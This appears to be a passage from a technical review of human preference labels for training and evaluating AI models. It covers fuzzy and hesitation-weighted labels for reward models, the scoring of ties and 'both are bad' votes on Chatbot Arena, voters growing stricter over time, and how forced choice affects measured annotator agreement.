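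Most of the results have no error bars. More importantly, the paper doesn't give the loss function used to train the reward model on the degrees. The improvement might have come from the hesitation degree, a finer scale, the rule for combining annotators' judgements, or five people whose judgements happened to be better. Training a second reward model on the same fuzzy labels, each reduced to a winner and a loser, would have tested whether the degrees helped. Du provides no link to data or code that others could use to run that comparison.

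The experiment is evidence that people can complete the protocol on a few thousand items. The other results are a reason to run a better test, but they are too weak to justify replacing a simpler label.

Later papers have not run that test. *Fuzzy logic in large language models* (Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand, 2026) reviews 70 studies and describes all of them as peer-reviewed, although Du's is a preprint. The review includes Du's paper in its classification tables but does not replicate or check the results. It classifies the paper as fully differentiable, meaning that a network can be trained through its fuzzy calculations, even though the paper contains no loss that uses the degrees. It also lists the paper both among studies with a probabilistic baseline and among studies with no baseline. The review reports accuracy gains of 1.5–3% from fuzzy methods, but these come from such different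 systems that they provide little evidence about preference labels.

### One way to turn four numbers into a loss

The following scheme is an illustration and not Du's method. Let each answer's net support be s = μ − ν, which lies between −1 and 1. The difference in net support can set a soft label p, and the average hesitation can set a weight w:

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{s_1-s_2}{4}, \qquad w = 1-\frac{\pi_1+\pi_2}{2},$$

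$$L = w\,\big[-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)\big].$$

Suppose the annotator gives the first answer (0.8, 0.1) and the second (0.3, 0.6). Their net supports are 0.7 and −0.3, so p = 0.75, and the average hesitation is 0.1, so w = 0.9. Training pulls the reward difference toward log 3, as in the running example, with nine-tenths of the usual force. Other labels give:

| First answer | Second answer | Soft label p | Weight w | Target for d |
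|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| (0.7, 0) | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0 |

This seems better than treating every tie alike. A tie from an annotator who knows nothing about either answer pulls the scores together a quarter as strongly as a tie from one who sees strong reasons on both sides. But two good answers still produce the same loss as two bad ones, even though their slider ratings differ. To keep that information, a developer would have to train on the ratings themselves or add quality anchors like those of Fang and colleagues.

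Weighting a pair also doesn't change its target reward difference. The weight only affects how closely the shared network fits that target when the pair conflicts with others. And the formula for p is arbitrary. Like the hand-set soft labels, it would treat a small but unanimous preference for the correctly spelled draft as disagreement.

A developer could check the formula by asking other people to make ordinary choices on some of the pairs. If 90% of them chose the better-rated answer when net support differed by 1, p should be 0.90 for those pairs. Setting p this way would make it an actual estimate of agreement, but would require collecting the kind of votes that the sliders were meant to improve on.

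*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses something close to weighting by hesitation, with a model as the annotator. The method trains a weak language model on preferences and has it label new pairs. It then trains a stronger model on every pair, giving the least weight to those the weak model labeled with low confidence. Because the confidence comes from a model, the method doesn't show that people's slider settings would work as well.

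Confidence weights, like the weights in HelpSteer2's scaled loss, can shift the balance between groups of people. If people who favor privacy tend to express themselves more cautiously than people who favor candor, the reward model will underestimate how many people favor privacy.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes real disagreement between people from unreliable judgements, such as those that change with the wording of the question. It suggests basing weights on annotators' consistency, variation between annotators and sensitivity to framing. Combining these into one weight would blur the distinction, because pairs on which people firmly disagree would lose influence along with pairs on which everyone guessed. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that weighting the training pairs improves reward models on human preference data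 in several settings. This supports weighting in general but does not show that hesitation is a good source of weights.

A different scheme would treat hesitation as a range of acceptable scores. For the statement "the first answer is better", the label (0.6, 0.2) gives the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. If these endpoints are win probabilities, they correspond to reward differences of 0.41 and 1.39. A loss could have zero gradient when d is within that range and a nonzero gradient only outside it, so the reward difference for the running pair would stay at log 3. The label (0.15, 0.05) would permit any difference from −1.73 to 2.94 and hardly constrain the model.

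*RewardUQ* (2026) covers reward models that predict lower and upper bounds on each answer's reward, which can be used to calculate bounds on the win probability. These intervals have the same form as a label with hesitation, but they describe the model's uncertainty about the true reward. That uncertainty can be high because the training data included few similar prompts, even if every annotator found the pair easy.

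### A training target that keeps the hesitation

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) specifies every step from uncertain labels to the loss, which Du's paper does not. The method is for classification, where an annotator assigns an item to one of several classes. Each label consists of a degree of belief in each class and a degree of uncertainty, all of which sum to 1. With two classes, this is the same triple as support, opposition and hesitation.

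The method converts the triple into a probability distribution over possible win rates. For two classes with equal prior probabilities, this is a beta distribution with parameters

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{2\mu}{\pi}, \qquad \beta = 1+\frac{2\nu}{\pi}.$$

One can read the fractions as numbers of imaginary votes. The label (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) counts as six votes for the first answer and two for the second, while (0.15, 0.05, 0.8) counts as 0.375 and 0.125 of a vote. The labels from the previous section become:

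| Label | α | β | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| (0.15, 0.05, 0.8) | 1.375 | 1.125 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The mean splits the hesitation evenly between the two answers, like one of the simple conversions in the previous section. But the standard deviation preserves the amount of hesitation, so the target differs between an annotator who is torn and one who doesn't know.

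To combine annotators, the method adds their imaginary votes. Suppose one person enters (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for the candid draft and another enters (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Their votes are 7 to 1 and 1 to 7, which total 8 on each side and give a group label of (0.44, 0.44, 0.11). Unlike Xu's operator, adding votes doesn't favor either draft. The group's hesitation is lower than either person's, which makes sense if the label estimates how a population splits. As with a plain average, a dataset would still need to keep the individual labels.

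The network outputs beliefs and uncertainty, and the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted distribution differs from the target. A standard reward model couldn't use this loss directly, because the difference between two scores gives a win probability but not the uncertainty about it. The model would need an additional output for each pair, or a spread for each answer's score.

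Vasilakes and colleagues first tested how well the method recovers true labels from simulated annotators. With unreliable annotators whose confidence varied, its F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, averaged 0.61, while majority voting and the plain average of votes both scored 0.19. Much of this advantage came from information about which annotators to trust. After the researchers removed the unreliable annotators, the new method scored 0.83 and majority voting scored 0.80.

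On real data, the method's F1 scores were close to those of simpler approaches:

| Dataset | Majority label | Soft label | Beliefs and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10S) | 0.645 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Medical relations (MRE) | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
| Abuse of chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 0.886 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 0.605 | 0.611 | 0.588 |

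Plain soft labels did better than the full method on three of the four datasets, including the photograph dataset, the only one that recorded how confident each annotator was. None of the datasets contained confidence, reliability and disagreement together, so the full method has not yet been tested on the kind of data it was designed for. For now, the results give a developer little reason to collect hesitation in addition to several ordinary votes.

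### Fuzzy labels in later evaluation work

Other researchers have used fuzzy labels to evaluate text, though "fuzzy" can mean different things. In *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge*, Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to assess medical students' messages to a simulated patient. Seven judges rated 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, using ordered levels such as "unprofessional", "borderline" and "appropriate". Zheng and colleagues call these levels fuzzy sets, but the judges picked one level and did not give degrees of membership.

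The votes could have supplied degrees of membership. If four judges call a message borderline and three call it appropriate, its degrees might be 0.57 and 0.43. Zheng and colleagues instead kept only the most frequent level and trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which also ignores the order of the levels. For a message that the judges called "safe", the loss is the same whether the model predicts "dangerous" or "mostly safe", provided it gives "safe" the same probability in both cases. The best models were right on 82–84% of messages for each criterion, which shows that a model can learn the majority verdict but not whether fuzzy labels would have improved it.

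*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) uses real fuzzy numbers, but derives them from a language model's judgments. The model rates how much more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9, and reports its confidence. The method turns each score into a triangular fuzzy number, which has a lowest, a most plausible and a highest value. Higher confidence brings the lowest and highest values closer to the most plausible one. The method then calculates fuzzy weights for the criteria and converts them to ordinary numbers.

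Suppose the model rates correctness as 3 times as important as style and, for illustration, that a score of 3 covers the range from 2 to 4. With full confidence, the range shrinks to exactly 3, and correctness gets a weight of 0.75. With a confidence of 0.5, the range is 2.5 to 3.5 and the weight is 0.748. With no confidence, the range stays at 2 to 4 and the weight is 0.743. Even a large change in confidence hardly affects the weight, because the lower and upper parts of the triangle nearly cancel in the final averaging.

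He and colleagues tested the method on 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is known to be better. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Judge model and rating scale | Direct scoring | Weighted criteria, ordinary numbers | Weighted criteria, fuzzy numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 1–5 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 1–10 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1–10 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
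| Qwen3.5-35B, 1–5 | 85.7 | 83.6 | 86.2 |

For the gpt-oss judges, most of the improvement came from splitting the judgement into criteria, and fuzzy numbers added a point or less, where one point is about six pairs. Fuzzy numbers helped the Qwen judges more, but mainly by recovering accuracy lost when the criteria were introduced. For the larger Qwen model on the 1–10 scale, no structured method beat direct scoring, which reached 87.4%. JudgeBench has known correct answers, so these tests don't show whether fuzzy numbers capture human preferences.

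*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) removes the limit on the sum of the degrees. Language models rate the truth, indeterminacy and falsity of a statement on three separate scales from 0 to 1. A model can therefore rate a statement as both strongly true and strongly false, which Du's rule forbids. In side-by-side annotation, this would let an annotator with strong reasons on both sides enter 0.9 and 0.9 instead of having to enter 0.5 and 0.5. But indeterminacy would need its own slider, because it could no longer be calculated by subtraction, and developers would have to fit one more number without an agreed meaning into the loss.

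## Ties and "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena have cast hundreds of thousands of tie votes, the kind of human label that the experiments with tie models lacked. LMSYS, a research organization, launched the site in 2023, and the company Arena (formerly LMArena) now runs it. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

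Unlike a tie, which compares the two answers with each other, a "both are bad" vote compares them with the voter's own standard and doesn't mean that they are equal. A voter may reject both of the bad replies to the student with the late assignment and still think that ignoring the professor's email is less harmful than inventing a death in the family, but can't record both opinions with one click. LMArena says there is no pressure to vote, so some people who can't tell which answer is better probably leave no record of their doubt.

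Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that replaces the tie with "both good" and "both bad". In *Add "both bad" option*, the user ChuckMcSneed asked for Arena's "both bad" button on Judge Arena, a site that compares AI judges. Its developers replied that A, B and tie already cover every case, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre". They are right if the votes only have to rank the models, but as another user complained, voters can't penalise both models for giving a high grade to a poor answer.

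### A tie as half a win

Chatbot Arena first ranked models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, A's expected score and its new rating after a battle are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

The actual score S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. The step size K is a setting that controls how far one result moves the ratings, and the University of Michigan (2025) notes that rankings can depend on such choices.

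Elo's expected score is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward difference worth about 174 points. The gap of log 3 in the running example is a lead of 191 points, which gives the leader an expected score of 0.75. With K = 4, the leader gains one point for a win, loses one for a draw and loses three for a defeat. The other model's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and a draw between equally rated models leaves both ratings unchanged.

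With ties, an expected score of 0.75 is not necessarily the probability of a win. Suppose that in 100 battles the leader wins 60, draws 30 and loses 10. Its average score is 0.75, and the wins raise its rating by as much as the draws and losses lower it, so the lead stays at 191 points.

The early code scored "both are bad" as ½, the same as a tie. A user who quoted this code in *Human level representation?*, an online discussion of the leaderboard, suggested counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence against both models. Both models would then have lost points to a common opponent, which would have preserved information that is lost when each gets ½.

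In late 2023 the leaderboard moved from Elo to a Bradley-Terry model. A tie still pulled the two ratings together, because the new method counted it as both a win and a loss for each model.

### Do draws mean that two models are equal?

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a draw should change the models' ratings. They used three datasets from Arena: 106,000 battles between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each dataset were draws.

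The researchers went through the battles in order, predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They predicted a draw if the two expected scores differed by no more than a set margin, which they chose using the first 5% of battles. The largest margin they tried was 0.45. The running pair's expected scores, 0.75 and 0.25, differ by 0.5, so they would always predict a win for the leader.

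They did this with four rating systems. Besides Elo and a Bradley-Terry model that updates after each battle, they used Glicko-2, which tracks how uncertain and volatile each rating is, and TrueSkill, which treats ratings as bell curves and was designed for matching Xbox players. The table shows the share of results that each system predicted correctly on two of the datasets, in percent:

| Rating system | Search: all updates | Search: draws ignored | Images: all updates | Images: draws ignored |
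|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9 | 45.0 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.3 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| TrueSkill | 46.9 | 46.9 | 47.2 | 47.5 |

The rating systems were still tested on draws even when they weren't updated on them. Across all three datasets, skipping updates on draws raised accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. As a control, the researchers skipped the same number of updates at random, including wins and losses. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain doesn't come simply from fewer updates.

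Ignoring draws also spreads the ratings apart. In the example with 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses, the lead grows from 191 to 311 points. A system with wider gaps predicts fewer draws, which could raise overall accuracy even if the ratings were no better. Tang and colleagues tested for this effect by varying the margin. At any given accuracy on wins and losses, the ratings that ignored draws also predicted draws better.

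The improvements are real but small, and the predictions are still poor. Always guessing "draw" would be right in 30–40% of battles. Part of the Bradley-Terry gain may also be due to an oversized rating update for draws. Tang and colleagues' formula applies a full win and a full loss for each draw, which moves the ratings twice as far as half a win would.

To find out what produces draws, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of battles normally end in a draw, a factor of 1.37 raises that to 48%. This makes sense, because a weak model and a strong one will both correctly answer a question like how to spell "assignment".

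Across all 106,000 text battles, draws were about equally common whatever the gap between the two models' ratings, except in the largest tenth of gaps, where they were 4–11% less likely. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend mostly on the question rather than on the models being equally able.

### Why tie rates can still fall as the gap grows

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. Lee measures the gap between two models by the preference margin, which is the winner's share of decisive votes minus one half, so a 75 to 25 split gives a margin of 0.25. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate fell as the margin grew, with a correlation of −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% across these pairs and 21.1% for pairs with a margin of at most 0.1.

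The results may differ partly because Lee compares pairs of models, while Tang and colleagues look at single battles. Averaging hundreds of votes per pair evens out the mix of easy and hard questions, but in a single battle the question has a large effect. Averages can therefore correlate strongly even when single votes are hard to predict. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because a tie rate that doubles for close pairs should also have been visible when Tang and colleagues grouped thousands of battles by rating gap.

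The two papers also measure closeness differently. Lee uses the votes between the two models being compared, while Tang and colleagues use overall ratings, which depend on results against every opponent and may be wrong about a particular pair. Tang and colleagues also sort the rating gaps by percentile, which hides their size.

The size of the rating gaps matters because ties fall slowly at first as the gap widens. Lee's median margin was 0.32, equivalent to a gap of about 265 points. Arena battles are usually closer. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's data, the stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes, about what a gap of 120 points would give.

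The third difference is what counts as a draw. Tang and colleagues' figure of 30–40% is close to the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes in the larger log, so they probably counted both. Lee, whose figure is 11.4%, seems to have counted only ties. Whether a voter rejects both answers should depend on how good the better one is rather than how close the two are, so counting those votes as draws would weaken any link between draws and closeness.

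The table illustrates both effects. It uses the Rao-Kupper model, in which voters declare a tie when they perceive only a small difference, and assumes that equal models tie 21% of the time. The last two columns add a constant 17% of "both are bad" votes:

| Rating gap | Ties | Relative to equal models | Ties and "both are bad" | Relative to equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0% | 1.00 | 38.0% | 1.00 |
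| 100 | 19.4% | 0.92 | 36.4% | 0.96 |
| 191 | 15.9% | 0.76 | 32.9% | 0.87 |
| 265 | 12.6% | 0.60 | 29.6% | 0.78 |

At a rating gap of 100 points, ties and "both are bad" votes combined are only 4% less common than between equal models, a difference that would be hard to see in Tang and colleagues' chart. At 265 points, ties alone are 40% less common, roughly in line with Lee's figures. The two findings are therefore compatible, because ties do depend on how close the models' ratings are, but the question the user asks may matter more over the gaps typical of Arena. Repeating Tang and colleagues' analysis with only tie votes, and with gaps measured in rating points, would test this explanation.

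Separating ties from "both are bad" votes might also strengthen the link between ties and easy questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that voters rejected both answers in 14.7% of battles on easy English prompts, compared with 17.1% in their whole sample. Easy questions therefore seem to produce more ties but fewer "both are bad" votes, and these differences partly cancel when a researcher combines the two kinds of vote.

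### Dropping, halving or penalising ties

Anyone who estimates the gap between two models has to decide what to do with the ties. For the 100 battles with 60 wins, 30 ties and 10 losses, the options give very different results. The last column uses Lee's formula for the number of votes needed to detect a margin δ with 90% probability, n ≈ 2.63/δ²:

| Treatment of the 30 ties | Leader's share | Margin | Rating gap | Votes needed |
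|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 86% | 0.36 | 311 | 21 |
| Count each as half a win | 75% | 0.25 | 191 | 42 |
| Count them against the leader | 60% | 0.10 | 70 | 263 |

Lee made the same comparison on Arena data, using the margin that a tenth of pairs fall below. This margin was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with ties counted as half-wins, and 0.093 with ties counted against one model. The reported numbers of votes needed were 186, 300 and 385, respectively. The closed formula gives lower counts for these margins (149, 239 and 304), so the ratios between the counts are more informative than the exact counts.

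Lee concludes that including ties makes small differences harder to detect. When ties count as half-wins, this is an artefact of the formula, which assumes that every vote is a full win or loss. Counting ties as half-wins reduces the margin, but it also makes scores vary less from vote to vote. With that lower variation included in the calculation, the example requires about 30 votes, including ties. If ties are dropped, it requires 21 decisive votes, which also takes about 30 votes to collect. The two methods therefore give different estimates of the gap but are about equally good at detecting it.

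The third method, which Lee calls pessimistic, can widen the leader's margin because it counts ties against whichever model comes first in the pair's fixed order. If the weaker model comes first, the leader in the example gets 90% of the votes and the margin rises to 0.40, more than if the ties were dropped.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, scores a tie as 0.5 but a "both are bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. This is reasonable for measuring how often a model satisfies people. But a researcher who used these scores to compare the two models would count each 0 as a win for the other model, even when the voter had rejected both.

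### A threshold for rejecting both answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a voter who perceives the quality of the two answers as q_a and q_b and has an acceptance threshold r. The voter presses "both are bad" if

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose the answers in the running example have qualities of 1.10 and 0. A voter with a threshold of 0.5 picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 1.5, the same voter rejects both, although the difference between them is still log 3. The threshold acts like the human opponent that the early user proposed, since both models lose to it. The formula leaves out the tie button.

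It is less obvious what a rising threshold does to the remaining votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that the stronger model's share of decisive votes stays the same only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that remain. The noisy judge behind the Bradley-Terry model meets this condition exactly. If independent Gumbel errors are added to each answer's quality, the probability of rejecting both is

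$$P(\text{both bad}) = \exp\!\big(-(e^{q_a}+e^{q_b})\,e^{-r}\big),$$

where q_a and q_b now stand for the qualities before the errors. With Gumbel errors, the higher perceived quality says nothing about which answer achieved it. Votes for the two answers therefore disappear in proportion:

| Threshold r | First answer wins | Second answer wins | Both are bad | First answer's share of decisive votes |
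|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 63.4% | 21.1% | 15.5% | 75% |
| 1.01 | 57.5% | 19.2% | 23.3% | 75% |

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

To see whether voters' standards had changed, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used only votes on models that should have stayed the same. They kept dated versions that companies promise not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, and models whose weights are public. They excluded names such as gemini-pro, which can later refer to a newer model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of "frozen" models.

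They then estimated how the votes changed over time within each pair, so that differences between pairs could not affect the trend. The results, in percentage points a month, were:

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

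Only the trends in "both are bad" and decisive votes were statistically distinguishable from zero. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. "Both are bad" votes became more common in all fourteen, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The votes in the two periods were 5.3 months apart on average.

If voters had become more demanding and "both are bad" had drawn votes evenly from the other buttons, ties would have fallen by about 0.4 points a month. The estimate for ties is too imprecise to rule that out, but decisive votes fell faster than they would have under an even loss. Tang and colleagues' results suggest this may be because many ties come from easy questions that both models answer correctly, which even a demanding voter has no reason to reject.

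The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and they covered a small set of early models, and levelled off from December. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore comes mainly from 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast.

Frozen models can get worse votes for reasons other than pickier voters. People may ask harder questions, but controlling for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags lowered the trend only to 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. A company might also change the hidden instructions or length limit of a supposedly frozen model, but the trend was still 1.16 among models whose answers kept a stable length. Changes to the website don't explain the trend either, since it was 1.03 to 2.61 points between one change and the next, depending on which changes the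 researchers counted.

The trend was positive in all 28 such checks and statistically significant in 27. Its size is less certain, because half the votes came from pairs that were on the site together for about two months or less, and pairs judged over at least six months had a trend of only 1.10 points.

### The same voters became pickier

The public log contains a scrambled code for each voter's network address, so the researchers could follow voters over time. Among 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. The increase was 2.30 points when they compared votes from the same code on the same pair of models, at least a month apart. This estimate uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68, but it is the most direct evidence that individual people changed.

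Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Among the first votes from each code, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points with each month of arrival. These people had no recorded experience of Arena, so they may have formed their standards by using other AI systems. They may also have been a different kind of user.

Seeing one good answer didn't seem to affect a voter's next vote. If voters judged each pair against the last one they saw, a strong model in one battle should have made them more likely to vote "both are bad" in the next. The site picks the models, so this comparison is close to an experiment. When the better model in the previous battle was rated 100 points higher, the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. These results are more consistent with voters slowly adjusting to better AI than with voters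 reacting to the previous battle.

Over the same period, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points. A typical model from August 2024 would have an expected score of 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### Correcting the drift with frozen models

Someone who tracked each model separately would have thought nearly all of them were getting worse. Of 18 frozen models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average increase was 1.40 points a month.

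The drift was similar for all 18 models, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could estimate it for each model from the others. They measured the monthly change in the "both are bad" rate on all frozen pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted it from the model's own change. For example, if voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's battles in January and 20% in April, while the rate on the other pairs rises by 4 points, the corrected rise is 1 point. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

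The correction removes a shared change but doesn't identify its cause. Voters may have raised their threshold, or they may have read more closely and noticed more flaws. The average quality of Arena's models also rose at an almost constant rate, so researchers can't use the data to separate the effect of exposure to better AI from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. The codes identify network addresses rather than people, and the log contains no text, so nobody can use it to check whether voters judged similar answers differently. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

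The log also ends in August 2024. LMArena (2025) has since released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, which could help show whether the drift continued. But the site launched a new interface during those months, so a comparison would have to separate the effects of the interface from changes in the voters.

Because of this drift, a label such as "acceptable" in training data depends on when the annotator gave it, and a developer who combines such labels from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate judgement of whether each answer is acceptable. The forced choice would also record which of two bad answers was less bad.

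The drift can affect a leaderboard even if voters' preferences between models stay the same. In the threshold example, the first model won 75% of decisive votes throughout. If each "both are bad" vote counts as half a win, its lead shrinks from 157 to 140 points as those votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3%. The order of the models is much less sensitive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated ratings with both kinds of draw as half-wins and again without draws, and found a correlation of 0.999 between the two sets. The gaps between models could still have changed size, because shrinking every gap by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged.

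### How Arena counts these votes now

Arena's *FAQ* says that votes feed a Bradley-Terry model and that they count only if they are cast while the models are anonymous. It doesn't say how ties are scored. Arena-Rank, the open-source package behind the leaderboards, implements the Bradley-Terry model and an extension that adjusts for features such as style. LMArena's announcement of the package doesn't mention a separate model for ties.

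According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged every change to its ranking method since July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists no change to the scoring of ties or "both are bad" votes up to late October 2026, so both probably still count as half a win for each model.

Arena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. A model's rank spread is the range of ranks that its confidence interval and those of the other models allow. Two models can be tied in this sense even if voters rarely press the tie button, because they may just have too few votes. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to battles between less frequently sampled models, which widened the confidence intervals and created more ties of this kind.

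In May 2026, Arena changed the mix of votes in its leaderboards. It had been turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into battles between two random models, and it began to count the votes from these battles. It discards the battles that users skip, so every vote from this source is for one model over the other.

The leaderboard now combines two treatments of ties. Suppose that out of 100 votes, 60 would favor one model, 10 would favor the other, and 30 would be ties, and that in the new battles voters skip instead of declaring a tie. The ordinary battles would then imply a lead of 191 points and the new ones a lead of 311. If Arena showed the pair equally often in both settings, the combined lead would be about 234 points. Arena corrects the new votes for a bias toward the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the same company as the model in the earlier chat. Neither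 correction accounts for the missing ties, so a pair's estimated gap can change with the share of votes from each source.

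## What forced choice does to measured agreement

Arena's vote totals and agreement figures both depend on which buttons the site offers. Researchers use agreement figures to decide whether human labels are reliable and whether to trust an automatic judge (a language model that rates answers in place of people).

### The same answers, rated singly and in pairs

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. In one task, the students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose the first, the second or "None", and said whether the better one was a little or much better. The same two students judged each pair in both tasks, at different times and in a different order.

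| Agreement between the two students | Rated singly | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa on preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |

When annotators rate each answer separately, the one with the higher rating counts as preferred. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them, though developers often use this claim to justify side-by-side annotation.

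The figures can also be used to estimate how often two students agreed on a tie. Students chose "None" in 20% of comparisons, and exactly one of the two did in 22% of pairs, so both did in about 9%. When one student chose "None", the other therefore did too about 45% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Equal single ratings look less meaningful. If they also made up about 20% of the total, as the paper suggests, the same calculation gives a match rate of 20%, no better than chance.

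Suppose the comparison had been a forced choice, with no "None" option, and undecided students had tossed a coin. The labels would have been worse, yet raw agreement would have risen from 59% to about 66%, because two people who guess between two options often match. Unweighted kappa, which corrects for chance matches, would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.31.

Researchers usually evaluate automatic judges by exact-match agreement, which does not correct for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements and concluded that this measure therefore overstates how well judges tell answers apart. Du's agreement index has the same weakness.

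### Is it the item, the annotator or the format?

Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' labels were at least three points apart. Few items were ambiguous in both tasks. The two sets had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means identical sets, and the sizes of the disagreements in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.2. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of annotators than on the items.

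The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because two labels per item give only a very rough measure of ambiguity. Suppose half of all pairs had an obvious winner, the other half split people evenly, and nothing else affected the labels. If two new people judged each pair in each format, the correlation between disagreement in one format and disagreement in the other would be only 0.33, because two people would agree by chance on half of the evenly split pairs. The study used the same two people both times, so stable personal tastes should have raised the correlation further. The observed correlation was only 0.2, which suggests that the students were inconsistent, but not that the format made them so.

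Each student's own preferences matched across the two tasks 60% of the time. In the repeat test from the first section, where the format stayed the same, preferences matched 68% of the time. The data and options differed between the two comparisons, but ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch that Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute to format. Having some students repeat the same task would have separated this inconsistency from the effect of format.

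When they also pooled all four labels for each pair, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, rose from −0.69 to −0.11 on the ambiguous pairs and fell from 0.72 to 0.55 on the clear pairs. They take this as a sign that the tasks measure different things, but agreement in both groups would move toward the average anyway, because the pairs were selected for whether two labels happened to clash or match, and new labels were then added.

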